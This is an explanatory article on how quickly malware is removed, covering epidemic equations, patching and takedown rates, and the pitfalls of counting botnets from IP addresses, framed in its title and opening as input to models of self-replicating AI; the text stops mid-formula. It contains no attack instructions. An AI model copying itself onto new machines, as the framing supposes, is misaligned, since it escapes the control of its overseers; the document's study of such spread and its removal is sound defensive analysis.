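# How fast malware is removed: measured patching, cleanup and takedown rates, and what they imply for models of self-replicating AI

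## What the removal rate is and how it decides whether malware persists

Malware is software that runs on a computer against the interests of the computer's owner. Worms copy themselves between machines over a network, and the viruses of the 1980s and 1990s travelled on diskettes and in shared programs. How many machines such malware reaches, and for how long, depends on how fast infected machines infect others and how fast they stop being infected. The removal rate, usually written γ (gamma), is the chance per unit of time that an infected machine stops being infected for any reason, such as the owner running an antivirus program, reinstalling the operating system or throwing the machine away. Models of AI systems that copy themselves onto new computers contain the same term.

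The mathematics comes from the study of disease. In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a theory of epidemics that sorts a population into groups and tracks how people move between them. Computer virus researchers later applied it to machines.

### The SIR equations

Take a network of N machines. S of them are susceptible: they have the flaw that the malware exploits, and no infection yet. I of them are infected and can infect others. R of them are removed, which means that they can neither catch the malware nor pass it on. The SIR model describes the flow with three equations:

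dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

β (beta) is the transmission rate, the number of new infections each infected machine causes per unit of time while nearly all other machines are still susceptible. The factor S/N accounts for the growing share of attempts that land on already infected or immune machines as the outbreak continues.

Factoring I out of the second equation gives dI/dt = (βS/N − γ)I, so the number of infected machines grows only while the susceptible share S/N is larger than γ/β. At the start S/N is close to 1, so an outbreak can begin only if β is larger than γ. (Some papers, such as *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002), define β per pair of machines, which makes the condition for growth S > γ/β.)

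Suppose 1,000 machines caught the malware at the same moment. If γ is constant, the share still infected after time t is e^(−γt). The half-life, when this share reaches one half, is ln 2/γ, or about 0.69/γ. The mean infected time is the area under the same curve, 1/γ. It is longer than the half-life because a minority of machines stay infected far longer than the rest. In a fully susceptible population, a machine that infects β others per unit of time, for an average time of 1/γ, infects an average of β/γ others in total. This average is the basic reproduction number, R0.

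Suppose N is a million machines, β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.1 per day. Then R0 is 5, the mean infected time is 10 days and the half-life is 6.9 days. The number of infected machines first grows at β − γ = 0.4 per day, doubling every 1.7 days. Growth stops when a fifth of the machines are still susceptible, and at that point about 478,000 are infected. If γ were 0.6 per day with the same β, R0 would be 0.83. One infected machine would then lead to six infections on average, including its own, before the malware died out.

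An R0 above 1 makes an outbreak possible but does not guarantee it. If malware starts from a single infected machine, the chance that it dies out early is γ/β, or one in five in the example with R0 = 5. Even a large outbreak ends in the plain SIR model, because nothing replaces the susceptible machines it uses up. Malware that lasts for years needs a fresh supply of them, either new devices or machines that someone cleaned but did not patch. Models in which infected machines go straight back to the susceptible group, with no removed group, are called SIS models. With a fresh supply of susceptible machines, malware can settle at a steady level if its R0 is above 1 and disappears if its R0 is below 1.

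The formula R0 = β/γ assumes that every machine can reach every other equally easily. When they can't, the threshold depends on how the machines are connected. Draief and Massoulie, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, showed that a small initial infection stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius. The spectral radius grows with the density of connections, and it equals the number of neighbours when every machine has equally many. A few very well-connected machines raise it, so eliminating malware may require a higher γ than the average number of connections would suggest.

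A removal rate also differs from a probability of removal. At γ = 0.1 per day, 9.5% of infected machines recover within a day, close to 10%, but at γ = 1 per day, 63% recover, not 100%. In *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, Chen, Gao and Kwiat compared a model that advances in discrete steps with an older continuous one. With 10,000 machines, a transmission rate of 5 per step and a removal rate of 1 per step, the continuous model settled at 8,000 infected machines and theirs at about 4,750. The results differ because a removal rate of 1 clears every existing infection at each step of their model, while the continuous model leaves 37% in place over the same period. Shorter steps, with rates scaled to match, would close the gap, though they took the lower figure as a sign that their model was more realistic.

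### Patching, cleanup and takedown

Writers on malware use "removal" for processes that act on different parts of these equations. Patching fixes the flaw on a machine, so that the malware can no longer get in that way. A patch on an uninfected machine moves it from the susceptible group directly to the removed group. If owners patch at a rate ρ (rho) per susceptible machine, the first equation gains a loss:

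dS/dt = −βSI/N − ρS

The removed group gains the same number, ρS. The equation for infected machines does not change, and patching affects it only by reducing S.

Cleanup takes malware off an infected machine, so it belongs in the term γI. Rates for different causes add up. If owners clean infected machines at 0.08 per day and retire them at 0.02 per day, γ is 0.1. Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, keep the processes apart in a model of internet-connected devices. They call the patching of susceptible devices "vaccination" and the disinfection of infected ones "treatment", and infected devices leave their group at the treatment rate plus the rate at which devices wear out. In their threshold formula the treatment rate shortens the infected time directly. The vaccination rate enters only through the number of susceptible devices that remain. (Their threshold number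 is the square root of R0 as defined above. Both pass 1 at the same point, but a value of 3 in their notation corresponds to an R0 of 9.)

An administrator who removes a worm and installs the patch in the same hour moves a machine from infected to immune. If the administrator only removes the worm, the machine becomes susceptible again. For example, a reboot was enough to remove Code Red, a worm that infected some 350,000 web servers on 19 July 2001, but Zou and colleagues note that the rebooted server could then be reinfected.

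A takedown disables a malicious site, server or account through its host, registrar or provider, without changing anything on the infected machines. Ghosh and Kumar describe malware that enters a device and then waits to be activated through a command-and-control server, the computer from which an attacker sends orders. If a hosting company shuts down the only such server, the waiting devices never start to spread the malware. If active devices also need the server to spread it, their β drops to zero in a single day while γ stays the same. The machines remain infected, and an attacker who regains contact can use them again. Many machines stayed infected in this way after defenders cut off the controllers of Conficker, a worm from 2008.

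Suppose instead that there are many servers, that providers disable each one at a rate τ (tau), and that a machine which loses its server never finds another. Machines then leave the spreading population at a rate γ + τ, so takedown acts like cleanup, except that each takedown removes a group of machines at once. Phishing sites, web pages that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, are simpler because the sites themselves are being counted, so their takedown rate is the removal rate.

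Observers cannot always tell these processes apart. For Code Red, David Moore and colleagues counted a machine as deactivated once they saw no more unsolicited traffic from it, and more than 150,000 machines met that criterion before the end of 19 July. Some had been patched, some had only been rebooted, and others were still infected but sat behind a new filter that blocked the worm's traffic. The count of deactivated machines then jumped at midnight, Universal Time, because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading then.

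### What patching does on its own

Patching alone can end the growth of an outbreak, and the time it takes follows from the equations. Suppose that patching begins at time zero at a constant rate ρ, and that infections use up so few machines that their effect on S is negligible. Then S/N = e^(−ρt), and the equation for infected machines becomes

dI/dt = (βe^(−ρt) − γ)I

Growth stops when βe^(−ρt) has fallen to γ, which happens at

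t = ln(β/γ)/ρ

In the earlier example, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1 per day. If owners also patch at a rate of 0.05 per day, half of the vulnerable machines are patched in about 14 days. Starting from one infected machine, the number infected peaks at about 119 after 32 days, compared with a peak of 478,000 without patching. Doubling the patching rate lowers the peak to 11, and doubling γ instead lowers it to 10.

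After the peak, the patching rate ρ and the cleanup rate γ no longer have similar effects. Once nearly every susceptible machine is patched, the remaining infections decline at rate γ. If nobody cleans anything, γ is zero, the formula gives an infinite time, and the number of infected machines climbs towards a ceiling (at most about 22,000 in the example) and stays there. A patching curve therefore does not give γ. The curve for Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that came to light in 2014, measures only ρ, because Heartbleed let attackers read a server's memory but left no infection to clean up.

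Anyone who knows R0 can use a patching curve to work out when growth will stop. Growth ends when the unpatched share falls to 1/R0, even if the patching rate changes over time. With an R0 of 5, the unpatched share has to fall to 20%. If the curve flattens out at 30% because the remaining owners never patch, patching alone will not stop the growth.

Code Red shows how much faster a worm can spread than owners patch. Chen and colleagues simulated it with 500,000 vulnerable servers and two scans per second from each infected server, which makes β about 0.00023 per second. Servers leave the infected group at 0.000022 per second, and owners patch at 0.000002 per second. On these figures R0 is close to 11, and patching alone would take about two weeks to stop the growth. The real worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. It was due to start spreading again on 1 August, and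 by then people had downloaded Microsoft's patch over a million times. The second wave did much less damage, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the number of patched machines.

Delays in patching make an outbreak worse than the formula suggests. If patching starts ten days late in the example above, the infection first grows 55-fold unchecked, and the later peak is 55 times as high. Williamson and Leveille included such a delay in *An epidemiological model of virus spread and cleanup*, where a virus spreads freely until antivirus companies have a signature, the pattern a scanner uses to recognise it. Williamson (2002), in *Computer Viruses*, had already drawn the typical outbreak as a quick rise and a slow fall, and attributed this shape to a response that starts late and proceeds slowly. He also complained that epidemiology concentrates on spreading, although most of the money is spent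 on remediation.

### Where the models came from, and where they got γ

Ghosh and Kumar credit the first SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model of malware to Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, who published it in 1991. The model, which White, Kephart and Chess (1995) summarise in *Computer Viruses*, has a birth rate, at which an infected computer infects others, and a death rate, at which people find and remove infections. A cleaned computer can catch the virus again. If the birth rate is below the death rate, the virus cannot spread widely. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, used this threshold to partly explain why only a small fraction of known viruses turned up in real incidents.

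IBM recorded the date, place and size of every virus incident in a population of several hundred thousand PCs over six years. These records show how often viruses got in and how many machines they reached, but not how quickly they were removed. The death rates in the 1995 paper's simulations are round figures for illustration. The birth rate is five times the death rate in one simulation and 10% below it in the other.

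The same paper has the best early evidence that removal decides which malware survives. Around 1992, file viruses, which attach themselves to programs, and boot viruses, which sit in the part of a disk that starts the computer, caused roughly equal numbers of incidents. By the second quarter of 1995, boot viruses caused nearly 90%. White and colleagues traced the change to Microsoft Windows. Windows often failed to start on a PC with a typical file virus, so the user had to remove the virus, knowingly or not, before going back to work. With a typical boot virus, Windows ran normally and nobody noticed the infection. Antivirus software could not explain the change, since even old versions detected all the common viruses of both kinds. Faster removal explains much of the change, but this is not a clean test of γ, because a PC that cannot start Windows also passes on fewer infected files.

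News reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March 1992, and people all over the world checked their PCs. They found far more of other viruses than of Michelangelo. Reported incidents fell for the next few months, then rose again. This burst of cleanup had reduced I without changing the everyday rates, which determine where I settles.

Researchers added patching to worm models about ten years after Kephart and White's work. Zou and colleagues objected that the Kermack–McKendrick equations remove only infected machines, whereas people fighting a worm also protect susceptible ones. They added a separate group for protected machines, which grows faster as more people learn of the worm, and lowered the infection rate β as the worm's traffic clogged the network. With these changes, the model had Code Red infecting roughly 60% of susceptible online servers by 19:00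 on 19 July, compared with almost all of them in an earlier model without removal.

They chose γ and four other parameters to make the solution match the Code Red data it was supposed to explain, and they wrote that predicting future worms would require a way to determine such parameters beforehand. Later models still don't provide one. *E-UDE* (Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) combines differential equations with a small neural network and fits the combined model to Code Red scan records.

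| Model | What removes infected machines | What removes susceptible machines | Origin of the removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Cleanup, after which reinfection is possible | Nothing | Round figures for illustration |
| Zou and colleagues | A rate γ that leaves machines immune | Patching and filtering, faster as awareness grows | Chosen to match the Code Red curve |
| Chen and colleagues | Cleanup without a patch, plus patching | The same patching rate | Supposed |
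| Ghosh and Kumar | Treatment, plus ageing of devices | Vaccination, users' own resets and ageing | Treatment rate assumed, between 0 and 1 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Cleanup without a patch (γ), plus active response and congestion | Nothing | Fitted to Code Red scans |

Two of these models give a removal rate for Code Red in units of real time, and they disagree widely. Chen and colleagues' figures amount to 0.079 per hour, or a mean infected time of nearly 13 hours. Kumar and colleagues started their fit at 1.2 per hour and ended at 1.355. That rate is 17 times as fast and implies a mean infected time of 44 minutes, even before counting their other two loss terms. Their fitted infection rate, β, is 0.0026 per hour, so β/γ is about 0.002 and the worm in their model could hardly spread from machine to machine. New infections have to come from the neural network's correction and from a term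 for outside attacks, which they built from the scan record. Although the model follows the observed curve closely, its removal rate, γ, is not a credible estimate of how fast people cleaned servers.

The removal rate γ is hard to estimate from the rising half of an outbreak, because early growth depends on the difference between the infection rate β and γ. A worm with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1 per day grows at a rate of 0.4 per day, and so does one with β at 1.4 and γ at 1.0. But the first has an R0 of 5, so patching has to reach 80% of machines to stop it, while the second has an R0 of 1.4 and requires only 29%.

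## Counting infected machines when only IP addresses are visible

It is better to measure γ while an outbreak is shrinking, because removal then accounts for more of the change in the number of infected machines. This requires repeated counts of infected machines over weeks or years, but nobody has a list of them. Observers usually have a log of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections on the internet. The number of addresses can differ greatly from the number of machines, because one machine can appear under dozens of addresses in a month and dozens of machines can share an address.

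### How observers find infected machines

A botnet is a group of infected machines, called bots, that an attacker controls together. A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the connections that bots would otherwise make to their command-and-control server. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how this worked for Conficker. Each bot generated 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them, so the attackers had to register only one to send orders. Researchers worked out the algorithm that generated the names, and defenders registered or blocked them first. The defenders' servers then logged the IP address and time of each connection attempt they received.

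A sinkhole misses infected machines that are turned off or behind a firewall that blocks the connection. It also records some uninfected visitors, such as search engines and other researchers. It works only until the attackers stop the bots from looking up the same domain names.

Worms that scan for new victims also leave traces in network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses where no legitimate traffic should arrive. A slow scanner takes time to hit a small telescope. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) used a 65,000-address telescope's records of Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and similar devices. A Mirai bot that sends 25 packets a second has a 95% chance of hitting that telescope within two hours. Many Mirai infections last only a few hours, so some end before the telescope records them.

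Researchers can also look for infected or vulnerable machines by probing every IP address. These scans cannot reach most machines behind a firewall or a shared connection, and network operators can block the scanner, as some did with scans for Heartbleed. Some botnets have no central server, and their bots find each other through a shared directory. Researchers crawled the directory of one such botnet, Hajime, every 16 minutes.

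Honeypots are decoy machines that wait for attacks, and spam traps are email addresses that nobody uses. Both record only the bots that attack or email them. A bot that stops sending spam disappears from a spam trap's records, whether its owner removed the malware or its operator switched it to another task. Each source covers a small part of the infected population. Asghari and colleagues cite a comparison of 85 blacklists in which independent lists typically shared less than 1% of their entries.

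### What "botnet size" means

In 2007 Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues argued that reports of botnet sizes contradicted each other because nobody had defined "botnet size" well. They measured many botnets and got widely different sizes depending on the metric. Two of their definitions are now common. The footprint is the total number of machines infected over some period, and the live population is the number in contact with the controller at the same time.

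In the epidemic equations, I includes infected machines that are temporarily switched off, so it is larger than the live population. It is smaller than the footprint over any long period, because the footprint still includes machines that owners have since cleaned. The live population can show removal if machines spend about the same share of each day online throughout the study, but the cumulative footprint cannot, because it never shrinks.

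Reports often give a figure without specifying which of these it measures. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that botnet sizes are reliable only to a very limited degree and that few reports explain how the sizes were measured. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* describes a botnet of Apple Macs that observers had put at between half a million and a million machines. One security firm later reported that infections had dropped to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000 bots. Anyone estimating γ from the lower count would conclude that owners were cleaning their Macs very quickly, but the higher count suggests little or no cleanup.

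### IP churn raises the count

Internet providers assign many of their customers an IP address for a limited time and then give them a new one. This reassignment, called IP churn, makes one machine look like several.

The best measurement of how much changing addresses inflate the count comes from Torpig, a botnet that stole bank passwords. Researchers registered the domain names that its bots were about to look for, and controlled the botnet for ten days from 25 January 2009, until its operators sent out new software that chose domain names differently. Each bot sent an identifier computed from the model and serial number of its hard disk, so the researchers could recognise a machine after its address had changed. Because the identifier was not quite unique, they combined it with details such as the version of the operating system. After discarding 114 hosts that probably belonged to other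 researchers, they counted 182,800 infected machines. Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted their servers, which is nearly seven per machine, though one machine used 694.

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |

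Judged by addresses, Germany had twice as many infections as the United States. It actually had fewer than half as many.

The size of the error depends on the period over which observers collect addresses. Suppose a provider assigns a new address every d days, and an infected machine makes contact often enough to reveal each one. Over a period of T days, the formula that Böck and colleagues derive gives an average of

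1 + T/d

addresses per machine. The 1 is there because the period usually begins partway through an assignment. With a new address every day, a machine shows up under eight addresses in a week but only 1.04 in an hour. Torpig's records agree with this pattern. Its bots made contact every 20 minutes, and within a single hour there were only about 1.3% fewer bots than addresses. Within a day the two counts differed by 36.5%.

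Shin and Gu (2010), in *Conficker and Beyond*, collected 24,912,492 addresses from a Conficker sinkhole in the first eight days of January 2010 and counted each as a victim. They acknowledged that the number might not be exact, but said the Torpig study had found only a slight difference between the number of addresses and the number of machines. The difference is slight over an hour, but over eight days it is large. If Torpig's overall ratio of addresses to machines held for Conficker, which infected a different mix of countries, their addresses would represent about 3.6 million machines. Their own data contain a strong hint that machines were changing addresses. About 1.7 million of the addresses belonged to one Chinese domain, and more than 99% of those had names containing the word "dynamic", a common label for addresses that a provider reassigns.

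### NAT, firewalls, outages and IPv6 lower it

Network address translation (NAT) lets all the machines in a home or office share one public address. Some providers also put many customers behind a single address (carrier-grade NAT). Infected machines that share an address count as one, so NAT lowers the count. Proxy servers, which pass on requests for many users, have the same effect.

About 79% of Torpig's machines were behind a NAT device or something similar. This had little effect on address counts where only one machine in a household was infected. But 9,336 bots on private networks shared just 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two thirds of them. For Hajime, Böck and colleagues found signs of two or more bots running at the same time on 9.5% of addresses.

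An infected machine that has always been behind a firewall that blocks outgoing connections can't reach a sinkhole, so it is never counted. If an administrator installs the firewall later, the machine drops out of the count and appears to have been cleaned, as happened with some of the servers infected by Code Red.

Sinkhole outages also lower the count, and they do so for all machines at once. The Torpig researchers lost their main domain name on 31 January after someone complained about it, and avoided a gap in their data only because they had registered a backup. An outage near the end of a study makes the estimated removal rate too high, while one near the beginning makes it too low.

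Conficker's sinkhole could not directly observe addresses in IPv6, the newer and much larger system of internet addresses. A machine that moved to IPv6 could therefore disappear from the logs while still infected.

### When a wrong count still gives the right rate

A count can be far too high or too low and still decline at the correct rate. If observers record c addresses for each of the I infected machines, they count

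A = cI

If I declines at a rate r and c grows at a rate g, the count declines at r − g. When c is constant, g is zero and the error disappears, however large c may be. (The decline r equals γ only if there are no new infections.)

Suppose 100,000 machines are infected, half of them are clean a year later, and their provider assigns each one a new IP address daily. An observer who collects addresses for a week finds 800,000 at the start of the year and 400,000 at the end. Both counts are eight times too high, but the half-life calculated from them, one year, is correct.

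Suppose the provider switches from daily to weekly reassignment during the year. Each machine then uses two addresses a week instead of eight, and the weekly address count falls from 800,000 to 100,000. The apparent removal rate is 2.08 per year instead of 0.69, and the apparent half-life is four months.

A slow drift in c, the number of addresses per machine, matters only when removal is also slow. If c falls by 10% a year, for example because providers are introducing carrier-grade NAT, the estimated removal rate will be about 0.1 per year too high. That error is negligible for malware that owners remove within days, but for Conficker, which declined at about 0.47 per year in the median country, it would be more than a fifth of the rate.

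NAT can also distort the rate even when no provider changes anything, because c rises as people clean the machines behind each address. If each address starts with three infected machines behind it and owners clean each machine independently, only an eighth of the addresses (½ × ½ × ½) have no infected machine left when half the machines are clean. The observer sees a 12.5% decline in infected addresses, while the number of infected machines has fallen by 50%. The error is smaller if one person cleans all the machines in an office on the same day, and it doesn't arise where each address has a single infected machine.

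### Why following single addresses fails

Another way to measure removal is to take the addresses infected on one day and check how many are still infected later. Address churn causes an error in this measurement that does not cancel even when the churn is constant.

In a hypothetical network, 1,000 infected machines each have their own address. Owners clean them at a rate of 0.01 per day, which gives the infections a half-life of 69 days. The provider reassigns addresses at random at a rate of 0.1 per day, so a machine keeps an address for ten days on average, and few of the abandoned addresses pass to another infected machine. An address on the initial list of 1,000 then stops showing an infection at a combined rate of 0.11 per day, either because someone cleaned the machine or because the machine moved to a new address.

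| Day | Machines still infected | Original addresses still showing the infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 905 | 333 |
| 30 | 741 | 37 |
| 60 | 549 | 1 |

The apparent half-life is 6.3 days, less than a tenth of the true one. Subtracting the reassignment rate would fix this only if that rate were known very precisely, because a 10% error in it here is as large as the whole cleanup rate. Where a provider changes every address daily, nearly all the listed addresses stop showing signs of infection within a day, whether or not the owners clean their machines.

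Abandoned addresses sometimes pass to other infected machines. In one Vietnamese block of 65,536 addresses, Shin and Gu recorded Conficker infections at 40,278 addresses in eight days. An address in such a block can stop showing the infection and then show it again when a different infected machine starts using it, which looks like a reinfection or a failed cleanup.

An identifier inside the malware solves the problem only if it survives events such as restarts, updates and address changes. Torpig derived its identifier from the hard disk, so almost nothing short of a new disk would change it. Hajime bots choose a new identifier whenever they restart, and a software update from the botnet's operators restarts them all. Following identifiers across an update would therefore show a mass cleanup that never happened. Böck and colleagues chose a 28-day stretch of data without an update. Mirai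 has no deliberate identifier that survives a change of address, but a flaw in its random number generation lets researchers recognise the same infection at a new address. They can do this only until the device reboots, which also removes Mirai from memory.

### How the Conficker records became usable

Asghari and colleagues had Conficker sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014, but the worm sent no identifier comparable to Torpig's. The logs contain 223 million unique addresses for 2009, when reported estimates of the number of infected machines were between 7 and 15 million, and still contain 120 million for 2013.

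A subscriber in the Netherlands can keep an address for months, while in Germany the address typically changes every 24 hours. In February 2011, the number of unique German addresses rose steeply when the collection period was lengthened from three hours to a week, and the Dutch number rose much less. New infections were an unlikely cause, since the daily count was stable.

The Conficker study averaged hourly counts of unique addresses instead of using weekly totals. For a machine with a new address every day, this cuts the overcount from eightfold to about 4%. However, most Conficker bots contacted the sinkhole only about once a day, so an hourly count includes only a fraction of them. This doesn't affect the decay rate as long as the fraction stays the same. But if people gradually used their old infected PCs less often, the count would fall faster than the number of infections.

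The researchers had no clear way to correct for NAT, which lets several machines share one IP address. They compared the number of internet subscribers with the number of addresses in each country, concluded that Indian providers widely put customers behind shared addresses, and left India out. They also left out Malaysia, where the count dropped and fluctuated for months at a time, most likely because of a filter on traffic leaving the country. That left 62 countries.

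The sinkhole was sometimes down, usually for a few hours but once for several weeks. To find the affected data, the researchers compared each weekly value in the worldwide series with the median of the two months around it, and discarded the 10% of values that lay furthest away. They reasoned that infections do not suddenly disappear and then return to their previous level. The method suits short outages, because one or two bad weeks barely move a two-month median. An outage of more than a month would pull the median down too, and if fewer than 10% of the weeks are bad, the fixed cut removes some good data. They decided against smoothing the series because that would also alter the good values.

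The researchers treated the remaining gaps in the data as noise, including bots behind firewalls and some logs that the sinkhole's operators never received. This is reasonable if the gaps stayed constant. But if firewalls gradually spread over the six years, fewer bots would be visible, which would look like cleanup.

Even after all these steps, the data showed a massive drop in infections in China near the end of 2010, while other countries declined smoothly. Asghari and colleagues found clues that sudden growth in IPv6 use might be responsible, but they did not establish this. If they are right, much of the apparent cleanup in China came from the change in addressing rather than the removal of malware.

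Churn also affects comparisons between two sets of logs. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, 15% of the IP addresses logged for another botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's logs. Matching the addresses day by day reduced the figure to 6%.

### Correcting counts over longer periods

Hourly counts leave out machines that are off at the time, so they cannot show how many machines had an infection over a week or a month. Böck and colleagues tried to recover that number from a long list of addresses. Their method, CARDCount, applies the formula 1 + T/d separately to each network, using measurements of how long that network's customers keep an address. If A is the number of addresses from one network over a period T, and d₁ to dₙ are n measured assignment lengths, the estimated number of machines is

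A × (1/n) × Σ dᵢ/(dᵢ + T)

If a network changes its machines' addresses daily and 800 infected addresses appear there in a week, it has about 100 infected machines. Adding up the estimates for each network gives the size of the botnet.

They tested CARDCount on RIPE Atlas probes, small measuring devices that volunteers connect to their home or office networks. Each probe has a permanent identifier, so the true number is known. They compared CARDCount with a plain count of addresses and with an older method, which adds up the peak number of simultaneously active addresses in each network. In a harder test, they kept each probe's data for any given hour with a probability of 30%, to imitate bots that come and go. The first three columns of figures below show each estimate divided by the true number. The last two show estimates for real botnets in early 2018.

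| Method | Probes, 1 day | Probes, 28 days | Probes, about a month, 30% of hours | Hajime, 28 days | Mirai, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All addresses | 1.14 | 5.12 | 4.96 | 33,496 | 37,389 |
| Sum of peaks | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 3,521 | 2,673 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7,269 | 8,654 |

The probe results are good evidence that the correction works on stable devices with patchy records, but the evidence for real botnets is weaker. Böck and colleagues describe CARDCount as 51.6% more accurate than the older method for Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai, but nobody knows the true size of either botnet, so these percentages only measure how far the older estimates fall below CARDCount's. The method also needs data on how long each network's customers keep their addresses. Enough data was available for only 39 networks, which contained 1.5% of Hajime's addresses and 3.9%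 of Mirai's. Like every count of addresses, CARDCount misses machines that share an address.

Corrections from one botnet may not apply to another. Böck's *On IP-Based Botnet Measurements* (2024) tracked several botnets of internet-connected devices for eight months and found that a bot's lifetime varied with its country and network. It also simulated botnets that detect and shut out observers, and found that tracking them can take a hundred times as many addresses.

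A more basic problem with using CARDCount to estimate γ is that it assumes each machine stays infected for the whole period. Suppose a network reassigns addresses daily and its list for one week contains seven infected addresses. They could belong to one machine infected all week, or to seven machines each infected for a day. CARDCount estimates about one machine in both cases, although the removal rates differ at least sevenfold. Using a shorter period reduces the problem, and an identifier that stays with each machine, like Torpig's, removes it.

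## Estimating a removal rate from scans and infection records

If each machine has an identifier that doesn't change, researchers can follow a cohort of infected machines and measure how long infections last from the first and last times they saw each one. Without such identifiers, they usually have only a stock, the total number of infected machines at each count, and must infer removal from changes in that total.

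*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed a cohort of 220 customers of a European internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai. The provider shared its records of which customer had which IP address, so the study could keep following customers whose addresses changed. Asghari and colleagues instead measured a stock, the number of IP addresses with Conficker infections in each hour.

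### Infections that outlast the study

Suppose researchers watch 100 infected machines for 30 days. Owners clean 40 of them, after an average of 10 days, and the other 60 are still infected when the study ends. Those 60 infections lasted at least 30 days, but the researchers don't know how much longer. Statisticians call such records censored.

If the removal rate is constant, the standard estimate is the number of removals divided by the total time that machines spent infected under observation:

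γ = removals / machine-time observed

The 40 cleaned machines contribute 400 machine-days and the other 60 contribute 1,800. The estimated removal rate is therefore 40/2,200, or 0.018 per day, which means a mean infected time of 55 days and a half-life of 38 days. With only 40 removals, the uncertainty is large. If owners act independently, the 95% interval is about 0.013 to 0.025 per day, or a mean infected time of 40 to 75 days.

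Dropping the 60 uncleaned machines gives a mean of 10 days, less than a fifth of the estimate. That mean includes only machines cleaned within 30 days, so it could never exceed 30 days even if most infections lasted for years. Treating the 60 machines as if they were cleaned on day 30 gives a mean of 22 days, which is also too short.

Cyentia, a security research firm, made the same comparison using 1,000 records of software flaws on companies' machines, 250 of which were still open. These are patching data, but the arithmetic is the same.

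| Treatment of unfinished cases | Mean, 100 infected machines | Mean, Cyentia's 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 days | 70 days |
| Counted as removed when last seen | 22 days | 108 days |
| Constant-rate estimate | 55 days | 144 days |

Even the last figure for Cyentia's flaws is doubtful. If flaws were closed at a constant rate, after a mean of 144 days, about 53% would still be open after three months. Cyentia estimates that about 36% are, using a method that does not assume a constant rate.

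### The Kaplan–Meier curve

That method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, lets the hazard change with time. The hazard is the removal rate at a given age of infection, among machines still infected at that age. For each day, researchers divide the number of removals, d, by the number of machines, n, that were still infected and under observation just before. The share of machines that remain infected through that day is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve, the share still infected after time t:

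S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t

In Cyentia's data, companies closed 10 of the 1,000 flaws on day 0, so the share still open was 0.99. On day 1 they closed 27 of the remaining 990, which lowered the share to 0.99 × (1 − 27/990) = 0.963. Another 23 flaws were still open at their last scan on day 1. These censored flaws count as open until that scan and then drop out of the calculation without counting as closures, so day 2 starts with 940 flaws.

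The half-life is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The mean depends on the whole curve, so calculating it requires further assumptions if the curve stops above zero, as Cyentia's does.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that cases which drop out of view have the same prospects as those that stay. Quarantine can violate this assumption. Çetin and colleagues' provider cut some infected customers off from most of the internet, which also hid their devices from the researchers' sensors, so the researchers had to log the time each customer spent in quarantine. Shared ownership can also distort the estimate. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), a study of how quickly website owners correct misconfigurations, found that sites with the same owner tended to change together, so it used a weighted version of the estimate to keep one owner with many sites from dominating the curve.

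### Why a falling count understates removal

A stock needs a correction for new infections. By the SIR equations, the rate of decline that observers see is

r = γ − βS/N

The removal rate is the net rate of decline, r, plus the number of new infections per infected machine per unit of time. Suppose the number of infected machines falls from 100,000 to 99,000 in a week. Then r is 0.01 per week, which gives a half-life of 69 weeks. But if 4,000 machines caught the malware during that week, owners must have removed 5,000 infections. The removal rate is then about 0.05 per week, and half of any group of infected machines would be clean in 14 weeks.

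Asghari and colleagues fitted each country's Conficker counts with a curve that rises to a peak and then declines exponentially. The median decline was 0.009 per week, or 37% per year. They label this rate γ, but it is the decline net of new infections. The worm kept spreading after patches were available in early 2009, and reinfection was a major problem at some companies. The counts also stayed near their peak for a while, with r about zero, even though people were cleaning machines the whole time. The true removal rate must therefore have been above 0.009 per week wherever infection continued, but we can't tell from the counts alone by how much. The researchers also tried fitting the SIR model, but in some countries different combinations of parameters matched the data equally well.

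For Mirai, the number of infected devices fell much more slowly than individual infections ended. The daily count on Çetin and colleagues' network fell from around 150 to under 80 during the experiment, a half-life of roughly five months. Among customers whom the provider had not notified, the median infection lasted 66 hours. New infections must have replaced nearly all of those that ended. The comparison is rough, because the daily count came from a network telescope that detected about ten times as many infected addresses as the feed the researchers used to select their cohort.

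### Snapshots over-represent long infections

About 37% of infections in that unnotified group disappeared from the telescope's records within an hour. A scan at one random moment each day would have a 1 in 24 chance of catching an infection that lasts an hour, but would always catch one that lasts a full day. Any list of machines infected at a given moment therefore overrepresents long infections.

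Suppose 20 machines catch some malware every day. Nineteen stay infected for one day and one for 81 days, so the mean infection lasts five days. At any moment 100 machines are infected, and 81 of them have a long infection, although only one infection in twenty is long. The mean total duration of the infections on these 100 machines is 66 days.

If T is the duration of an infection and E stands for the mean over all new infections, the mean total duration in a snapshot is

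E[T²]/E[T] = E[T] × (1 + CV²)

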